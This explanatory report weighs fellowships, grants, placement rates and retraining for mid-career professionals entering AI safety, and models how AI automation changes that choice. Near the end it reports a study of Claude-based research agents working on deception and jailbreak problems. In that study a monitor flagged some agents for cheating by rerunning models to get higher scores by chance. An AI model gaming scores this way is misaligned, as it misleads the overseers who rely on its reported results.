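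An experienced applicant who wins a place may still not be able to afford to take it. The engineer's household spends about $1,850 a week. Anthropic's stipend, $2,100 a week for six months according to Longterm Wiki, would cover that before tax but perhaps not after. MIRI's governance researchers offered fellows $1,200 a week for eight weeks in early 2026 (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*), so the engineer would have needed about $5,200 from savings. Fellows could work from home, which helps people with children, but the 40-hour week would rule out keeping a full-time job.

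A respondent quoted in the discussion of *Survey of AI safety* thought that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent did not object to this but wanted the field to do more. They thought it much more important to bring in experienced people who could start and run competent organisations, and who would know others like themselves, than to recruit more juniors. The rate at which Anthropic hires its fellows fits the internship comparison, though an AI company would naturally use its own fellowship to recruit. Whether a fellow hired by Anthropic counts as a success depends on what one thinks of working there, and Bengio has advised people who put safety first to leave such companies.

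### What the published results count

The available figures are hard to compare because each organisation counts something different.

| Programme | Who was counted | Period | What counted as success | Result | Estimate of what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI stipends | 2 people who had finished | From 2018 | A job in AI safety | 1 of 2 | None |
| Coefficient Giving grants | 4 recipients chosen for publicity | From 2020 | A career in the field | 4 of 4 | One recipient's guess of several months' delay |
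| BlueDot grants | 84 grants | To late 2026 | Not stated | Amount awarded only | None for the group |
| Successif advice | Over 200 clients | Not stated | Not stated | Over 400 sessions | None |
| High Impact Professionals course | 359 participants | Seven rounds, to May 2026 | A "high-impact" career in any cause | 79 (22%) | None for this figure |
| High Impact Professionals, all services | Everyone it supported | 2025 | A "high-impact" career move | Over 50 | $2.5 million of added value, including donations |
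| MATS, from Longterm Wiki | Former participants | Not stated | Work in alignment | 78% | None given |
| Anthropic fellowship, from Longterm Wiki | Former fellows | Not stated | A full-time job at Anthropic | Over 40% | None given |

High Impact Professionals has published the most useful series of results. An early funding appeal on Manifund reported that 16 of 49 participants (33%) had moved into high-impact careers. After six rounds, High Impact Professionals reported 55 of 284 (19%), and the figure is now 79 of 359 (22%). The first group was small, so the fall from 33% may be chance. People also need time to find jobs, so the count for the same group can rise. *Applications open for Impact Accelerator Program*, an earlier announcement by High Impact Professionals, reported 76 successes among the same 359 people.

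That announcement described the 359 as people who had completed the course, so the success rate among everyone who started is lower if others dropped out. The definition of success matters even more. High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* describes a further 160 participants as "taking concrete actions" such as skilled volunteering, and including them would triple the success rate to 67%. To its credit, the organisation counts the two groups separately, and it removed from its earlier totals a few career moves that did not go ahead.

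### How a placement rate shrinks

As with BlueDot's courses, some of the people who take a career-change course would have moved anyway. Let N be the number of participants, p the share who moved and q the share who would have moved in the same period anyway. The number of additional moves is

N × (p − q).

For the High Impact Professionals course, N is 359 and p is 0.22. Nobody has measured q, so the table tries several values.

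| Would have moved anyway | Moves expected without the course | Additional moves | Additional moves as a share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 61 | 17% |
| 10% | 36 | 43 | 12% |
| 15% | 54 | 25 | 7% |
| 20% | 72 | 7 | 2% |

If 15% of participants would have moved into AI safety anyway, a programme with a 22% placement rate raised the share who moved by 7 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to MATS, which admits perhaps one applicant in ten or fewer. Many people good enough to get in would have found research jobs without it, so the 78% figure could greatly overstate its effect.

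A programme with a small effect can still be worth funding if it is cheap. High Impact Professionals estimated its added value in 2025 at 16.2 times its cost, which implies spending of about $154,000, or roughly $3,100 for each of its 50 career moves. If only 25 in every 79 moves were additional, each additional move cost about $9,800, less than a sixth of BlueDot's average grant. This figure excludes the volunteers' time, and most of the moves may have been into causes other than AI safety.

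Help can also lead someone to move sooner when they would have moved anyway, as Bryce Cai thought his grant had done. If a $63,000 grant made someone start six months sooner and changed nothing else, the funder would have paid for six months of extra work at a rate of $126,000 a year, on top of the salary. This might be reasonable for someone with rare skills, particularly if the next few years matter most, but six months of extra work is a much smaller benefit than a whole career.

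The formula also leaves out the other applicants. When a course participant gets a job that 20 people were ready to do, the field gains only the difference between that person's work and what the runner-up would have done. The gain is larger if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or if the participant starts a useful organisation. A grantmaker therefore needs to know what kinds of jobs participants took as well as how many found one.

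The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* shows how to estimate q. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships to compare fellows with finalists, who had similar motivation. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting it. Some of the difference may come from selectors choosing the strongest finalists, but finalists are still a much better comparison than the general public.

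AI safety programmes could copy this method with little extra work. Lateral Workshop's organisers rejected some top candidates only because they had run out of places. A year later, they could ask both those people and the attendees what work they were doing. Choosing among equally good applicants by lottery would make the comparison fairer still. With 30 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect a rise in job placements from 10% to about 40%, but not from 10% to 20%, so several workshops would have to combine their results to detect the smaller rise.

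### From workshop to grant to founder

The writer who called it unreasonable to expect established professionals to resign for a three-month fellowship proposed an alternative. Organisers would first look for people with outstanding records and invite them to a short workshop, as Praxis did. Those who wanted to change career would then get a transition grant from BlueDot or Coefficient Giving. Finally, someone would match each with a co-founder or a team of advisers who knew the field, so that they could start an organisation together.

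The proposal is based on the view that experienced people already have the skills the field lacks, and could learn enough about AI safety from about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. The grant is also meant to reassure them. A successful lawyer who has just heard about AI safety may doubt that the field has a place for her, and money from a respected funder would suggest that it does. However, the grant doesn't guarantee her a job, and if the funder doesn't publish what happened to past recipients, she has little basis for judging how much the grant should reassure her.

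Critics questioned how much a weekend can achieve. The proposal advises organisers to cover many topics and leave out the field's internal disputes, since people who become interested can study these later. One commenter agreed that a short event should mainly aim to raise interest, but thought most people need help to get beyond a shallow version of an unfamiliar view. Leaving out the disputes could also cause problems for participants who then apply to BlueDot, which expects applicants to explain how their work would reduce catastrophic risk. They would find that hard to do convincingly if they had never heard the main disagreements.

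The same commenter was wary of recruiting heavily among debaters, who might argue persuasively for the wrong strategy. This worry matters most for founders, since a persuasive founder can raise money for a bad plan. Pairing the founder with an experienced adviser would help only if the adviser could stop the plan. The commenter thought the best argument for moving so fast was the belief that AI systems will soon be improving themselves. Anyone who accepts lasting damage to the community for quick results should do so deliberately.

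BlueDot's grant carries the same risk that makes fellowships unattractive, because recipients have to stop other work and may have no job at the end. They may get more money and time than fellows, but a parent with a mortgage faces much the same decision. Courses designed for busy people delay that decision. *Learnings from running programs for busy people* has a rule against asking participants to quit their jobs in the first week.

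MIRI's recruitment in 2018 came closer to solving this problem. Besides paying stipends, MIRI ran invitation-only workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, attended one and later joined the staff. MIRI had a vacancy to fill, whereas the organisers of Praxis and Lateral Workshop have to persuade other employers to consider their attendees.

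## Retraining compared with using the expertise one has

The recipient of a transition grant has to decide whether to use the time it funds to learn a new main skill or to find a use for the old one. The right choice depends partly on how many more years the work will matter and partly on which tasks AI systems will soon do on their own.

### The moves side by side

In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, an engineer recalls expecting, in summer 2023, to need a few years to build skills and contacts. The engineer found an AI policy job three months after leaving their previous job.

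| Person | Kind of move | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly | Retraining | About two years | Researcher at the AI Security Institute |
| Bailey | Retraining | About five months to a training place | MATS, later work on evaluations and alignment |
| Möhn | Retraining | Four years | Gave up research, later joined Ashgro in operations |
| Web developer (2017) | Retraining | One year | No offers, returned to web development |
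| Bengio | Same expertise, new problem | Two years from first warnings to opening LawZero | Leads his own research organisation |
| Aaronson | Same expertise, new problem | No retraining | Two years at OpenAI, then a group in Texas |
| Abungu | Same expertise, new problem | One year of study, then a doctorate | Legal researcher |
| Burnikell | Same expertise, new problem | No preparation known | Chief strategy officer at the AI Security Institute |
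| Whitmer | Same expertise, new problem | Not published | Heads a litigation nonprofit |
| Software engineer (2023) | New role without retraining | Three months after resigning | Job in AI policy |
| Moneer | Familiar skills, new employer | About a year | Adviser at Successif |
| Planning consultant | Familiar skills, new employer | About two years | Operations director at MATS |
| Holmes | Familiar skills, new employer | Not published | Research manager at MATS, then at the AI Security Institute |
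| Marais | Same job, new employer | Six months | First offer of paid work |
| Lau, Akin and Asmare | Same job, new employer | Not published | Senior posts at nonprofits |

Using existing expertise is not always quicker than retraining. The planning consultant offered skills he had had for decades, but his search for an employer took about as long as Souly's two years, most of which she spent studying. These cases are too few to establish a success rate.

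Both people in the table who gave up without a job in the field had tried retraining. This may not mean that retraining is risky, since they started in 2016 and 2017, when the field was tiny, and might have failed whatever skills they had.

Nobody in the table, except perhaps Aaronson, kept their old job and advised on the side. Doing so may be much more common than the published accounts suggest, because people who stay in their jobs have no career change to write about.

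### The case for learning a new skill

Some problems need a person who can train and examine neural networks. For instance, the lawyers who proposed law-following AI need technical researchers to test it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. But they were explaining why they had built AI agents to do the research, so the shortage is a weaker argument for retraining than it seems.

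How much retraining a person needs depends on the job they want. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* tells strong software engineers that they could apply immediately to contribute to experimental research, even without a background in machine learning. It recommends a doctorate from a top-ten machine-learning programme as a way to become a research lead. By that advice, an engineer content to run other people's experiments should apply first and study only if employers reject them, while one who wants to direct the research has a better reason to spend years on a degree.

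Retraining also makes sense for people whose field has little connection with AI safety. A petroleum geologist, for example, has no obvious counterpart in an AI safety organisation. If she likes mathematics, studying machine learning for two years may open more jobs to her than spending that time arguing that geology is relevant. The new skill would still be useful if AI safety organisations turned her down, as it was to the MIRI stipend recipient who became a data scientist.

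Studying can become a way to put off applying for jobs, which Successif calls "productive procrastination". Its advisers suggest identifying the skills a target job requires, then replicating a paper or working on an open research question instead of collecting certificates.

### The case for keeping the old one

The most obvious advantage of using existing expertise is speed. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that people without a background in AI could get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months. In surveys, organisations that 80,000 Hours considers effective often named operations as their biggest shortage. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gain in building the field would come from recruiting "amplifiers", his word for people who make a research team more productive by managing it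 well.

Marais and the planning consultant would find "a couple of months" optimistic, since employers who report a shortage may still reject most applicants. Expertise is more reliably scarce when few people have it at all. For example, an employer cannot use a course to give someone the 15 years of experience Whitmer had in litigating against large companies.

Experienced people who keep their specialty can also enter at a senior level. A retrained lawyer would compete with recent graduates for a junior research post, and might lose to them. Two years of study would also cost the household in the earlier example $192,000, plus tuition.

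Someone who stays in their current job gives up even less, and may have influence that no AI safety organisation could offer. Todd contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official, who is at the peak of their influence and could lose it by resigning. An official who drafts procurement rules for AI can improve them this year, but after moving to a nonprofit might spend the year asking a successor to do it.

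Even a small amount of outside work can be useful, as with the weekly coaching that led to Moneer's seat on an advisory board. But advisers rarely control what happens after they give advice, and someone with only an hour a week may never learn enough to notice that an organisation has asked the wrong question.

### How far skills carry between occupations

Economists have studied how much people lose when they change occupation. In *How general is human capital*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) found that task-specific skills, which people can take to other occupations that use the same tasks, accounted for up to 52% of wage growth. The detailed method and figures below come from their 2008 draft and may differ slightly from the published ones.

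They began with four German surveys, each of about 30,000 employees, who reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as teaching, repairing or planning. For each of 64 occupations, Gathmann and Schönberg calculated the share of workers who did each task. If q and q′ are the lists of shares for two occupations, the distance between them is

d = 1 − (q · q′) / (|q| × |q′|).

The distance is 0 if the occupations use the same tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no task in common. In an invented example with two tasks, 90% of people in one occupation teach and 30% do calculations. A second occupation, where the shares are 80% and 40%, is at a distance of 0.01 from the first. A third, where the shares are 10% and 90%, is at a distance of 0.58 from the first.

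Gathmann and Schönberg then combined these distances with social security records of more than 100,000 careers between 1975 and 2001. To estimate what each kind of skill was worth, they used workers who had lost their jobs when a plant closed, since these workers had not chosen to leave. For a graduate with ten years in an occupation, their estimates imply

loss of pay ≈ 10 × (1.0% + 2.3% × d),

where d now runs from 0 to 1 for the most distant move in the data. The 1.0% a year is skill that is useful only in the old occupation, and the 2.3% is skill that depends on the tasks. A graduate who found work in a similar occupation lost 12.3% of pay, which corresponds to a d of 0.1. One who had to move to a very different occupation lost 30.1%, with a d of about 0.87.

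By this measure, some moves into AI safety that look drastic may be fairly short. A school principal who becomes a career adviser still teaches, plans and deals with people. An engineer who becomes a lobbyist may make a bigger change, even if both jobs concern AI. But the measure covers tasks and ignores subject knowledge, so a contract lawyer who starts to write about AI liability has hardly moved, although she has months of reading to do. Scientists who change subject face a comparable setback, a loss in citations known as the pivot penalty.

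The study also gives employers some reason to be cautious about impressive CVs from other fields, because old pay was a much weaker guide to new pay when the two jobs were very different. After allowing for experience, the correlation between them was about 0.37 among graduates who made the most similar moves and about 0.15 among those who made the most distant ones.

All the workers in the study were men in West Germany, most in the first decade or so of their careers, and the records exclude civil servants and the self-employed. Pay is also a poor measure of how much a person reduces the risk from AI. The study is better evidence that distance matters than of what percentage of pay a 50-year-old lawyer would lose.

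### Two years of retraining or three months of orientation

A simple model shows when a longer preparation is worthwhile. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured most of its inputs:

value = p × c × (H − T).

Here p is the chance of getting useful work in the field, c is what the person would contribute each year, H is how many more years the work will matter, and T is the number of years spent preparing.

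Suppose an engineer can either spend three months learning about the field and then offer their existing skills, or spend two years retraining as a researcher. Each option has a 50% chance of success. The engineer would contribute 1 unit a year with existing skills and 1.5 as a researcher.

| Years that matter | Value of three months' orientation | Value of two years' retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
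| 5.5 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 15 | 7.38 | 9.75 |

The break-even point is five and a half years. To find it for other assumptions, let k be the retrained person's chance of success times yearly contribution, divided by the same product for someone who uses existing expertise. The two courses are equal when

H = (2k − 0.25) / (k − 1).

Over a three-year horizon, retraining has to make the engineer 2.75 times as valuable per year to break even, while over 15 years about 1.13 times is enough. If retraining doesn't make the engineer more valuable per year, it never breaks even.

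The break-even point depends heavily on the chance that retraining leads to a job. If that chance were 40% instead of 50%, k would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and the break-even point would rise from 5.5 years to almost 11. A long job search matters less, provided it takes equally long with or without retraining. Nine months of searching would raise the break-even point from 5.5 years to 6.25.

People disagree about H. 80,000 Hours has stopped listing mid- and senior-level jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change unless they relate to AI, because it thinks transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years (*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). Five years is just short of the break-even point in the example. But Todd plans for three scenarios, the slowest of which is a plateau lasting decades. People may also be able to help after transformative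 AI arrives. Laws and institutions would still need work, though a technical researcher might have little left to do.

Most people are uncertain about the horizon and may be inclined to put the average into the formula. An engineer who thought horizons of three and 15 years equally likely would then use nine years, and retrain. Retraining would remain the better choice until the engineer put the chance of the three-year horizon at 79%.

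This happens because the model counts every year equally, so a 15-year future gets five times as much weight as a three-year one. Suppose instead that each future counts equally, however long it is, and that the engineer's contribution depends on the share of that future's years spent working. Retraining is then worse if the engineer puts the chance of a three-year horizon above about 43%. So people who agree about the dates could still make different choices because they disagree about whether a year of work is worth more when few years remain.

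### How AI changes the choice in 2026

Someone who begins a two-year course now will finish around the end of 2028. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by then. A skill that is scarce now might no longer be scarce when the course ends.

This has already begun to happen to programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in such figures. Even if the true gain were much smaller, being able to write code to someone else's specification would be a weaker reason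 to hire a newcomer than it was when Souly left Microsoft.

Automated research is more directly relevant to retraining. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of AI agents on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and checked the model's score. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

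The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems and worked on tests the agents had not seen. For jailbreaks, the unseen test was StrongREJECT, the benchmark Souly helped to create. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average.

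The agents' time also cost much less than the researchers'. On the four problems where any human proposal worked, the agents overtook the best one after 8.6 hours on average. By then, five agents at about $4 an hour each would have cost roughly $170 in Claude usage, excluding the computers that trained the models. One researcher cost $1,200 for the full eight hours.

The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and all had published on one of the problems. Newcomers should find this especially discouraging, because someone who had just finished retraining would have less experience. The agents also did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs where they started from a researcher's idea.

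Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The models in the main experiments were small, and every problem already had a public benchmark. If nobody has learned to measure a danger, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

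If they are right, AI reduces the value of implementing well-specified experiments and finding the next variation on a known method, which are a large part of a junior research engineer's work. It increases the value of choosing the right problem and knowing whether a measurement can be trusted. StrongREJECT came from noticing that other researchers' scores were misleading, and the agents' work depended on someone having noticed this first.

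Checking AI's work has also become more important. Anthropic reports that human review of code is now a bottleneck. Speeding up one stage of a process makes the other stages matter more, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If review takes 20% of the time needed to produce a piece of software and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the whole process becomes five times as fast, and all the remaining time is review. Todd says engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever.

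People may not keep these advantages for long. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It also asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when its own researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researchers had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

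The evidence on non-technical work is also mixed. Todd expects social skills and judgement in messy practical situations to gain value because AI is still bad at them. He points out that radiologists remain in demand and well paid, even though AI can read scans, because they spend only about a third of their time on images. Operations, negotiation and litigation may keep their value for similar reasons. But Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. An organisation like that would need fewer recruiters and finance staff for the same amount of research, so existing expertise can lose value too.

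AI could also make shorter retraining worthwhile. Anthropic says its engineers now give Claude a goal and no longer have to supply the method. A barrister with an idea for testing whether a model will help a client commit fraud might have an agent write the software and run the experiment. She would still need enough technical knowledge to notice a bad result. In the August study, a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and in most of these cases the agent had simply rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A person who did not know that scores vary between runs could mistake the higher score for progress. Learning to recognise such errors probably takes months rather than years.

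In the model, automation mainly changes c. If AI halved the retrained engineer's contribution from 1.5 to 0.75 and didn't change the value of existing skills, the two years of retraining would never break even. If the training instead doubled the contribution to 3 by giving the engineer the judgement to direct many agents, it would break even in just under three years.
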